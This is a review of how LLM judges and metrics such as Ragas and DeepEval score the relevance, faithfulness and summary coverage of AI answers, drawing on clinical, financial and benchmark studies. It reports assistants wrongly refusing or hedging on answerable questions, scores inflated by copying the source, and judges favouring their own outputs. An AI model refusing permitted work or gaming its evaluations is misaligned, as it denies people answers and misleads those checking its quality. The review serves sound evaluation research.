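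Refusals and referrals are common in medical assistants. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* tested six chatbots on 62 questions about cancer. In 116 of the 372 replies (31%), the chatbot did not answer, and 18 of those replies added something such as advice to consult a doctor or a cancer support centre. Another 72 replies (19%) contained hallucinations. Ragas would probably score most of the 116 non-answers at or near 0, while a hallucinated reply that stayed on topic could score as well as a correct one.

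A few refusals can noticeably lower an average relevancy score. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* describes a Turkish medical assistant whose developers told it to avoid definitive diagnoses and to recommend professional consultation where appropriate. In 9 of 120 answers, the assistant said that the available context was insufficient. Response relevancy was 0.88 in Ragas and 0.90 in DeepEval. If the 0.88 is an average over all 120 answers and Ragas gave those nine a 0, the other 111 averaged 0.95. The developers graded clinical caution separately, at 0.93, so a reader can see how careful the assistant was.

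### What the score is useful for

Es and colleagues' relevancy metric is meant to detect answers that miss the question. They state that it does not take factuality into account, and neither library presents relevancy as a measure of truth. Langfuse argues that in many applications, answers that miss the question are more common than factual errors. For example, a bank customer who asks why the bank charged her twice may get a fluent explanation of how fees work. Relevancy can catch that reply without a reference answer.

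The score is also useful for monitoring a live product. Langfuse suggests judging 5% to 10% of real conversations and watching the trend. A sudden drop after an engineer changes the prompt or the model is a good reason to read the affected conversations.

Langfuse also defends giving refusals a low score, arguing that if they counted as relevant, an assistant could become more evasive without any change in its average. Langfuse's judging prompt therefore marks every refusal as not relevant, "even if refusing was appropriate", and records refusals as a separate score. This is reasonable for monitoring, provided that the developer publishes both scores. The relevancy score alone does not distinguish an assistant that wanders off topic from one that declines unsafe requests.

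The refusal rate does not show whether the refusals were right. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, tested this with 100 questions about Korean policy reports, ten of which the reports could not answer. They sorted replies into answers, clean refusals, and hedges, which admit that evidence is missing but offer related or speculative information anyway. A standard RAG system refused the unanswerable questions, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. A rule that scores all refusals as 0 would not distinguish the correct refusals from the mistaken ones.

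Khoeurn and colleagues' system tended to hedge on the unanswerable questions. A hedge contains some content, so it might not be flagged as noncommittal and might score higher than a clean refusal. To tell these cases apart, someone has to establish beforehand which questions the sources can answer. Khoeurn and colleagues had experts review the questions and documented their searches for the ten unanswerable ones, so the evaluation lost some of the convenience of a reference-free metric.

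### Agreement with human ratings

On WikiEval, Ragas picked the more relevant answer 78% of the time, but each pair included one deliberately incomplete answer. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Oro, Granata and colleagues, 2024) reports a more realistic test, in which three annotators with knowledge of the subject rated a RAG system's answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the rank correlation between their ratings and two Ragas metrics, answer relevance and answer correctness. Only answer correctness uses a reference answer.

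| Metric and judge | Books | Film scripts | Italian asset management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Answer relevance, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Answer correctness, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Answer correctness, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The annotators' scale combined correctness with relevance, so a metric that ignores correctness could not have matched it fully. Still, users care about that combination, and a high relevancy score predicted it poorly. Replacing GPT-3.5 with a stronger judge did not help on the books or the film scripts. With only 50 questions in each set, the correlations of 0.15 and 0.23 could be due to chance.

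Asking an LLM directly whether an answer is relevant may work better. The software company Snowflake tested its own judge of answer relevance on HotpotQA, a public set of general-knowledge questions, and reports moderate to substantial agreement with human labels after correcting for chance. The result does not show how such a judge would rate a referral to a doctor.

### GroUSE: testing judges on known errors

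A correlation summarises many answers at once, so it can hide a judge's failure to notice a particular kind of error. In *GroUSE*, Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024) borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where each test checks one behaviour. They wrote 144 tests, with 16 variations on each of nine questions. In one variation the answer is correct, in another it distorts a fact, and in another it wrongly claims that the passages contain no answer. The tests cover seven ways an answer can fail, only two of which correspond to something Ragas faithfulness or relevancy measures.

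| Failure | Measured by Ragas |
|---|---|
| The answer includes irrelevant information | Yes |
| The assistant answers although the passages do not contain the answer | No |
| The answer omits relevant information from the passages | No |
| The assistant wrongly claims that it cannot answer | No |
| The assistant correctly declines but adds unrelated information | No |
| A citation is missing or wrong | No |
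| The answer distorts a fact or makes an unsupported claim | Yes |

Muller and colleagues then checked how accurately Ragas and DeepEval, using GPT-4 as the judge, measured what they are meant to measure. Three people estimated the proportion of relevant and of faithful facts in each answer. A library passed a test if its score was within 0.2 of the human average. Both libraries failed many of the tests.

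Annotators gave a relevance score of 1.0 to an answer explaining why the dome of the Pantheon in Rome is so solid, but Ragas gave it 0.723. The answer described the concrete, arches and outer wall in detail, and Muller and colleagues attribute the low score to its many relevant statements. LLM judges often favour long answers, but a method that reconstructs the question from the answer can penalise detail. In another test, Ragas scored an answer's faithfulness at 0.75 instead of the expected 1.0 because the answer included extra facts that were irrelevant but faithful to the source.

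The researchers also built their own judging procedure, which treats refusals differently. An assistant that declines to answer gets no relevancy score. Separate yes/no marks record whether it declined when it should have answered, and whether it answered when it should have declined. GPT-4 passed 95% of the tests with this procedure, close to the human annotators' 96%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 71%. However, the prompts included a reference answer, so the 95% is not evidence for a reference-free judge.

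### Why a high correlation can miss errors

Muller and colleagues also compared each judge's test results with how well its grades correlated with GPT-4's on a separate set of 200 answers. Prometheus 2 is a version of the open model Mixtral trained specifically to evaluate text.

| | Mixtral 8x7B | Prometheus 2 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevancy: correlation with GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Relevancy: tests passed | 81% | 62% |
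| Completeness: correlation with GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Completeness: tests passed | 61% | 25% |

Prometheus 2 had the higher correlation on both criteria but passed far fewer tests. GPT-4 supplied the grades in this comparison, but the same problem can arise with human ratings. Rank correlation, like the WikiEval comparisons, tests only whether a judge ranks answers correctly. A judge can rank every answer correctly and still score bad ones above the pass mark.

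GroUSE is two years old, and its judge models are obsolete. Its tests also draw mainly on Wikipedia and focus on extreme cases. But the argument about correlation does not depend on which model is the judge.

### What has changed since GroUSE

Judge models have become more capable. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) reviewed GPT-5.2's verdicts and found them 99% accurate. It recorded separately whether an answer was correct, whether the passages supported it, and whether the search had found the right passage. The result is encouraging for that design, but it does not validate answer relevancy, which does not measure correctness.

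Some newer tests also look for specific errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) inserts a contradiction into the retrieved passages, has a model write an answer from the altered text, and tests whether judges detect the conflict with the original. The paper also describes ContextualJudgeBench, a 2025 benchmark of 2,000 answer pairs that tests whether judges recognise appropriate refusals as well as faithful answers. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) sets out a comparison of judges on 1,200 examples from 12 datasets, partly to help developers choose pass marks. LLMs produced the labels, although these were calibrated against human annotations for the source dataset.

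Judges still have some difficulty with cautious replies. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions and then give a useful clarification. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the clarifications, and two people checked 100 of its verdicts, half positive and half negative. The judge agreed with the people's consensus on 86, a kappa of 0.72. That is much better than the Ragas faithfulness judge did on the policy brief, but o4-mini was stricter than the people and often rejected clarifications they considered useful.

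## Summarization scores: checking for false and missing content

Faithfulness and answer relevancy can both miss omissions, so summarization scores add a check for missing content. Developers use them for text meant to be read in place of a longer document, such as an AI-written summary of a hospital stay, which may be all the next doctor reads.

### The lower of two scores

The documentation page DeepEval's *Summarization* defines the score as

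Summarization = min(alignment, coverage)

Alignment is the share of the summary's claims that agree with the source. To measure coverage, an LLM writes yes/no questions from the source, then answers each one from the source and again from the summary. Coverage is the share of questions for which the two answers match. By default, the LLM writes five questions and the pass mark is 0.5, but users can change the number of questions or supply their own.

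*A Step-By-Step Guide to Evaluating an LLM Text Summarization Task*, by Ip, a co-founder of the company behind DeepEval, explains the reasoning behind this design. Because the questions come from the source, the answer based on the source should always be "yes". If the answer based on the summary is "no", the summary contradicts the source, and if it is "idk", the summary has left something out. Alignment checks the summary's claims against the source, and a claim that the source never mentions counts against the summary. This is stricter than DeepEval's default faithfulness rule, under which an invented dose can pass.

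Using the lower of the two scores prevents a high score from hiding a low one. A summary with an alignment of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.2 would pass on its average of 0.6, but it fails on its minimum of 0.2.

Mastra, another software library, has a *Summarization scorer* that uses the same formula with up to ten questions. A judge answers them in a separate step using only the summary, because if it also had the source, it might answer from the source and hide what the summary left out. According to a warning in the documentation, a word-for-word copy of the source scores 1, so developers can easily raise the score by copying the source.

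DeepEval replaces the minimum with a weighted average when its Jev model does all the judging. The question of whether every claim agrees with the source has weight 2, and every other question has weight 1. There are two standard questions about coverage, plus any the user supplies. Suppose a user supplies five, and the summary has full coverage but includes an invented diagnosis. If Jev gives 0 for agreement and 1 for the other seven questions, the score is 7/9 = 0.78.

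Databricks, a data-platform company, offers DeepEval's score to its customers with the description "Is the summary accurate and complete?", but a summary can pass without being both.

### A summary without the anticoagulant

Suppose a patient's record contains 40 facts that her next doctor needs, including that she takes warfarin, an anticoagulant. An AI-written summary states the other 39 correctly but omits the warfarin.

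Alignment is 1.0 because everything in the summary is true. If the LLM is equally likely to generate a question about any of the 40 facts, the chance that one of its five questions concerns the anticoagulant is 5/40 = 12.5%. In the other 87.5% of cases, the summary gets a perfect score. When a question does concern the anticoagulant, coverage is 4/5 = 0.8, so the summary still passes.

Mastra recommends more questions for long documents. That makes the LLM more likely to ask about the drug, but each question then counts for less:

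| Number of questions | Chance of a question about the drug | Score if the question comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.95 |
| 40 | 100% | 0.975 |

A summary with much larger gaps can also pass. With five questions and a pass mark of 0.5, it fails on coverage only if it lacks the answers to three or more. A summary that omitted 10 of the 40 facts would pass about 91% of the time, and one that omitted 20 would pass half the time.

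DeepEval's strict mode turns any score below 1 into 0. The summary that omits the anticoagulant would then fail whenever a question about the drug came up, but it would still get a perfect score seven times in eight.

In practice, an LLM would not choose its questions at random, and might well prioritize an anticoagulant over a childhood ear infection. But even if it asked about the anticoagulant every time, the summary would score 0.8 and pass at the default threshold. Users can also write the questions themselves, which DeepEval recommends when they know what a good summary must answer. A hospital could then always ask about anticoagulants, but it would need a clinician to decide what else to ask, and a fixed list will miss whatever is unusual about a particular patient.

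### Deciding which facts matter

Omissions are often more common than fabrications in clinical summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier work in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-generated summaries of patient records and flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. The omission rate varies between systems. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, found low completeness scores for only 6.8% of summaries and attributed those scores to omissions rather than fabrications.

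Ip favors using questions, arguing that an LLM asked for an overall score tends to overlook missing details that people consider essential. The questions only partly solve this, because an LLM still has to decide which details to ask about. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the agreement between the models was low, with a kappa of only 0.177. With a written rubric for importance, two graders reached 0.662, although the models and details differed between the two tests.

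The general approach behind coverage does help. Fox and colleagues found that judges detected omissions better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. Their lists were much longer than five questions, averaging 25 to 33 core facts per consultation. Even so, the version that put the whole procedure into a single prompt detected an omission in only 36.9% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. The other version detected 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms. Both did badly when a note omitted the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere.

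Lin and colleagues used clinicians' past decisions to establish what matters. They trained a model on records from 5,000 hospital admissions (averaging about 580 sentences each) to predict which sentences a clinician would reflect in the summary. To check a new AI-written summary, the model ranks the sentences in the patient's record, and an LLM checks whether the summary covers the top 100.

They compared this method with one in which an LLM judged the importance of each sentence. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions from each method for 25 admissions, without knowing which method had found them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary flagged by the trained model and 3.3 flagged by the LLM. Requiring only one clinician's agreement is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that clinicians' own choices are a better guide to importance than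 an LLM's opinion. It also suggests that the summaries, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, often lacked several things a clinician would want.

### Agreement when clinicians choose the facts

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), one or more senior physicians read the discharge summary that a human colleague had written for each of 30 patients at Stanford. For each patient, they picked three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. They could start from an LLM's suggestions. A jury of ten LLMs then voted on whether each AI-written summary contained each fact.

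To test the jury, seven physicians answered the same questions about 60 summaries, 30 from a system using GPT-4o and 30 from one using DeepSeek-R1. On the GPT-4o summaries, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.92). Each physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67 (0.49 to 0.83). The interval for the difference just includes zero. On the DeepSeek summaries, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 above the single-physician average for those summaries.

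The comparison somewhat favours the jury, since a majority of ten votes usually contains less random error than one person's vote. Still, it is good evidence that LLMs can detect whether a summary contains a stated fact. It is not evidence for a reference-free metric, because the physicians' list is a form of reference answer. The jury would probably have detected the anticoagulant's absence if a physician had listed the drug, but would not have checked for it otherwise, as Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge.

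The list can also omit content that is missing from the human-written summary. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

The AI-written summaries had serious gaps when checked against the physicians' facts. GPT-4o included 48% of the key facts when it wrote the summary from a single prompt and 65% when it worked through the notes in several steps.

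### Grading summaries with a clinical rubric

Another approach is to have the judge grade a summary as a clinician would. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced a rubric for this purpose, the PDSQI-9. Its nine items cover whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible and succinct, whether it cites its sources and synthesises the information, and whether it contains stigmatising language. All but the last use a scale from 1 to 5.

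Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, gave LLM judges the rubric, the patient's notes and the summary, but no reference summary. On 40 test summaries, they compared the median score from seven physicians with the median from seven runs of the same judge. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters' scores change by the same amounts from one summary to the next and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated.

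The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five example evaluations in its prompt, reached 0.818 (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854). Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about five cents, while a physician needed about ten minutes. Replacing one of the seven physicians with the judge did not significantly change the group's correlation.

These results are good evidence that the judge's scores rise and fall with the physicians' scores. They are weaker evidence that the scores are at the right level, because Croxford and colleagues used a version of the intraclass correlation that measures consistency. It would be a perfect 1.0 if physicians gave three summaries 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gave them 3, 4 and 5. This matters because o3-mini typically either matched the physicians' scores or exceeded them by one point. Krippendorff's alpha, which does penalise such a shift, was 0.677.

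The summaries also came from three models of quite different ability, which may have made it easier to tell good summaries from bad ones. Croxford and colleagues caution that other tasks, such as answering medical questions, need separate validation.

### What changes when a judge replaces the experts

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested how many decisions would change if a language model judge replaced the experts. The audit used German documents from University Hospital Essen and six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. It covered four datasets and three judgment formats.

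| Format | Material | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a text on a scale | 105 summaries of medical reports and 97 summaries of nursing records | 57.2% of ratings changed category | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Choosing the better of two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one human-written and one AI-written | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Detecting errors | 710 sections of letters explaining test results and recommendations to cancer patients | The judge missed 10% of major or critical errors | 5% to 18% |

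These figures come from judges that had matched the experts well on the same data, so a hospital that chose a judge without such a test might get worse results. The first two rows are for gpt-oss-120b with example judgments in its prompt. The third is for a large Qwen3 model given the same written rules as the human raters. Across all models and prompts, the judges detected between 13% and 90% of serious errors. The lowest figure came from MedGemma, the only model in the audit with special medical training. The Qwen3 model that detected 90% also raised many false alarms.

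The rating errors were not random. This table shows the average difference between the judge's rating and the experts', in points on the five-point scale:

| Criterion | Medical reports | Nursing records |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

A developer who relied on this judge would overestimate the accuracy of the summaries, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. Clinicians rated the same summaries as more complete than the judge did, so its low ratings for thoroughness do not mean that it had found important omissions. Pakull and colleagues suggest that the judge rates longer text more highly, as LLMs are known to do. The judge also overrated the succinctness of the report summaries by 1.31 points, the largest shift in the audit.

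When the researchers showed the judges each pair of discharge summaries in both orders, the judges reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases, depending on the model. Every judge switched towards the AI-written summary more often than towards the human-written one. The experts preferred the human-written text in 84.6% of comparisons and the AI-written text in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. As a judge, gpt-oss-120b chose the human-written text in 66.3% and the AI-written text in 33.7%, with no ties. One of the judges had written the AI summaries, but others preferred them more strongly, so favouring its own work cannot be the main explanation.

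Pakull and colleagues also report that for ratings on a scale, the judges diverged most from the experts on items where the experts were unanimous. This result depends partly on the measure, which compares the distribution of the judge's ratings with that of the experts' ratings. When all the experts choose the same rating, any other rating from the judge counts as a large divergence. By average error in points, the judges were slightly closer to the experts on the unanimous items. The finding still matters because a different rating from the judge on those items can't be explained by a difficult case that divides experts.

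Adding the written rules to the prompt increased the average rating error for all six models. Adding example judgments improved most models' ratings, but no prompt improved results in all three formats for any model. A jury of three models did not do clearly better than a single judge.

The audit is limited by its use of expert ratings from only one hospital. Its judges are also open-weight models from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current models. Pakull and colleagues still see a role for judges in flagging texts for clinicians to review and, if developers report the biases, in comparing versions of a system. They advise against using a judge without human review.

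### How agreement can be high when most ratings change

Despite these differences, the judges in the German audit had fairly high agreement scores. Their overall agreement with the experts on the two rating datasets was between 0.62 and 0.87 on AC2, a version of the AC1 statistic for graded scales. The best judges' scores on the report summaries were in the range that researchers conventionally call almost perfect agreement.

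AC2 can be this high because it gives substantial credit for near misses. Pakull and colleagues used a form in which the penalty grows with the square of the difference between ratings. The largest possible difference on a five-point scale is four points, so a one-point difference receives (1/4)² = 1/16 of the maximum penalty, which leaves about 94% of the credit.

Suppose experts give 60 summaries a 4 and another 40 a 5, and a judge gives all 100 a 5. The judge has changed 60% of the ratings and cannot tell the two groups apart. Its average credit is 1 − 0.6/16 = 0.9625. AC2 estimates the agreement expected by chance from how widely the ratings spread across the scale, and here that estimate is about 0.394. The result is

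AC2 = (0.9625 − 0.394) / (1 − 0.394) ≈ 0.94

Whether this matters depends on how a developer uses the ratings. The judge and the experts accept the same summaries if the pass mark is 3, but if it is 5, the judge accepts 60 that the experts would reject.

Combining criteria can also hide weak agreement on one of them. On the nursing summaries, every judge had an AC2 above 0.9 for whether the text was comprehensible and organised, but only 0.45 to 0.68 for whether it was accurate. A high overall figure could therefore come mostly from criteria that have little to do with safety.

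The German audit and Croxford and colleagues' study therefore contradict each other less than they appear to. A judge that rates most summaries a little too highly can have a high intraclass correlation and a high AC2 even when more than half of its individual ratings are wrong.

### Four ratings that measure nearly the same thing

A rubric with several criteria is useful only if the judge can separate them. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues, 2026) tested this while comparing 62 summarization methods. Eight experts rated 80 summaries of biomedical abstracts for coherence, fluency, relevance and factual consistency. A jury of three LLMs from different companies rated the same summaries, and the researchers took the median. The experts and the jury both saw the key points written by the original authors, so the test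 was not reference-free.

The jury's ratings correlated at 0.87 with the experts' ratings for the same quality, higher than the 0.82 between a typical expert's ratings and the average of the other experts' ratings. But they also correlated at 0.85 with the experts' ratings for the other qualities, so the jury's ratings for factual consistency predicted the experts' ratings for fluency almost as well as their ratings for factual consistency. Baumgärtel and colleagues conclude that the jury was in effect measuring overall quality.

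Some of this overlap arises because the summaries came from two of the best methods and two of the worst, so many were good or bad in every respect. The experts still distinguished between qualities, giving one of the weak methods an average of 3.67 for fluency and 1.54 for relevance. Agreement was much lower among summaries from the same method, which is closer to what a developer faces when checking a single product. The Claude judge rated summaries from its own model family 0.30 points too generously relative to the other judges, though taking the median reduced the effect on the final scores.

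The study also included four factuality metrics, which use specialised models to check a summary against the abstract without a reference. These metrics gave their highest ranks to older methods that mostly copy sentences from the source, because a copied sentence is almost always supported. Their ranking of the 62 methods correlated at only 0.09 with the jury's, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for metrics that measure similarity to the authors' key points. An alignment score alone has the same weakness. The coverage check can lower the score of a summary that copies the wrong sentences, but only if the LLM's questions cover what those sentences leave out.

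## Systematic errors of the judge model

An LLM judge makes both random and systematic errors. Random errors largely cancel out when a developer averages scores over many answers. Systematic errors push scores in the same direction, so a larger test set only makes a wrong average look more precise. Some known systematic errors have shrunk in the newest models, but others have not.

### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

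A judge has to know some accounting to tell whether an answer about accounting is correct. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered every question, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect.

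In one question, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months to 31 December is $7,875. A judge model that treats the cash paid by that date as the expense might mark $3,000 as correct.

Five of the models then acted as judges, with either no reference answer, their own answer as the reference, or the expert's. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), split by whether it had answered the question correctly itself.

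| Reference given to GPT-4o | Marking one answer: it knew | Marking one answer: it didn't | Choosing between two: it knew | Choosing between two: it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| The expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Marking one answer at a time is closer to how developers score a product. GPT-4o did little better than chance at this when it had no reference and couldn't answer the question itself. Giving the judge an expert's answer largely solved the problem, and a much smaller judge with that answer could outperform GPT-4o without it.

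The reference doesn't have to be written by an expert as long as someone checks it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with expert-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.46 with no reference. With deliberately wrong references, it fell to 0.21. Unchecked references are therefore risky. GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's original references for the 40 maths and reasoning questions, and 15 of those references contained a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

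These judges date from 2024, and stronger models can answer more of the questions they grade. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on 350 comparisons in which one answer was objectively better. Kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gaps in a judge's knowledge are therefore a smaller problem than they were, though a judge can still know too little to grade a specialised question.

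A faithfulness judge also needs less knowledge of its own, because it has the retrieved passages. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on 500 test pairs. It was 0.645 with neither a reference nor the relevant knowledge, 0.852 with the knowledge and 0.919 with a reference. Some of the reference's advantage was artificial, because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference. According to the paper, a reference can also do harm when many different answers are acceptable.

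Judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and found that judges often relied on their prior knowledge instead. The same conflict could arise if a medical guideline changed after the judge's training.

### Errors the judge shares with the assistant

If a developer uses the same model as assistant and judge, the judge will be weakest on questions the assistant gets wrong. In the table, giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference made it a worse judge on questions it couldn't answer, since another answer with the same mistake would match the reference.

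Models from different companies share many errors, which limits the benefit of using another company's model as the judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Across the six leading models in the study, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as within Google's Gemini family (0.40).

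*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Jev, the model behind DeepEval's newer modes, made 92 errors. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected by chance.

These studies compare judges with one another rather than with an assistant, but a model is likely to have the same gaps as a judge and as an assistant. To test for this, a developer can have experts find a sample of the assistant's wrong answers and measure what share of them the judge flags. The judge may flag a much larger share of errors that researchers have inserted.

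*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical method for correcting the judge's errors can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

### Preference for its own writing

Judges may also favour text they wrote, even when it is no better, possibly because it is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, and other work in which judges favoured models that behave like them. A judge from another company could therefore still favour writing that resembles its own.

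A model may score its own answers highly because they really are better, so a simple comparison of scores can't establish self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a paper on medical answers, describes a better test, which compares the ranks that different judges give the same answer. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the model's bias is one place in its own favor.

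*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten recent judges. On average, GPT-5.5 scored its own work 0.86 points higher than other models' work and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. These gaps disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences, but labels that attributed a text to the judge or to another model did bias the scores, so developers should remove them.

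In Krumdick and colleagues' study, the older judge models were, on average, more likely to mark an incorrect answer as correct if they had generated it themselves. Providing an expert's reference answer reduced the difference.

### Length, tone and citations

Early LLM judges tended to prefer longer answers. Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge can come to treat length itself as a sign of quality. Researchers test for this by padding an answer without changing its content.

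Newer judges often penalise padding. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Padding the better of two answers made all five less likely to choose it, whereas the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama judge favoured padded answers, Claude favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Developers therefore can't assume which way a judge is biased. Penalising padding is usually desirable, but it could be a problem in medical advice if the judge treats an unrequested safety warning as padding.

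Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but this doesn't show that the judges handle length correctly. A good judge should choose the longer answer somewhat more often when the extra length makes it more complete.

Length also makes judging harder. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the bank Wells Fargo, found that when judges rated whether answers were grounded in retrieved text, they agreed less with human raters as the answers got longer. Long answers more often mixed supported and unsupported content, and a weaker judge frequently gave them full marks.

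Tone remains a problem for recent judges. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, which affected the 2026 LLM judges at least as much as older ones. The effect was also strong in typed decision models such as Jev, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would justify some of the changed verdicts.

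Adding an invented citation to the better answer also changed verdicts, although a judge may be right to distrust a fake source. Neither test isolates the effect of confident wording, which matters more in advice. Judges missed exaggerations in Mohammadi's pilot, which suggests that they may be too tolerant of confident wording.

### Order in paired comparisons

When a judge compares two answers, it may favour the first or the second because of its position. Researchers detect this position bias by swapping the answers. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed when they swapped the answers than when they repeated the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 LLM judges, 8 for Jev, and 37 and 21 for two older judges.

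Position bias has nearly disappeared in the strongest models, but a cheaper or older judge may still have it, as the German audit of discharge summaries found. The usual remedy is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This removes the advantage of either position, but doesn't make the judge better at identifying the better answer. In *Judging the Judges*, swapping the order lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on deliberately deceptive pairs.

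Faithfulness and other scores for single answers avoid position bias. But according to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, direct ratings of single answers vary when the judge rates the same answer again, cluster near the top of the scale and often tie, which makes it hard to separate good answers from excellent ones.

### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same input is repeatable, but it may not be valid, meaning that its verdicts may not reflect the property they are supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has the same problem. Developers sometimes run a judge several times and present its consistency as evidence of quality, but this tests only repeatability.

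Qwen 3 8B, one of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, reliably repeated the same mistakes. Its repeatability was 0.992 out of 1, the highest in the study, but it also had the worst position bias, with answers in one position winning about 69% of comparisons instead of half. Its kappa on the correctness test was only 0.29.

Tests built on known errors, like those in GroUSE, measure a judge's validity. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research showing that judges whose verdicts stay stable under irrelevant edits can still miss edits that should change the verdict.

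### Agreement with experts and with lay people

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared a judge model's preferences with those of specialists. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two models answer each one. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists, groups of lay people and GPT-4 then chose the better answers.

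| | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

The experts' explanations help account for the gap. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such dangers and focused on whether an answer followed the instructions. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted advice a patient could absorb.

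The samples are small. Each question is worth four percentage points, so the improvement from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert was equivalent to one question in each field. GPT-4 is also much weaker than current judges.

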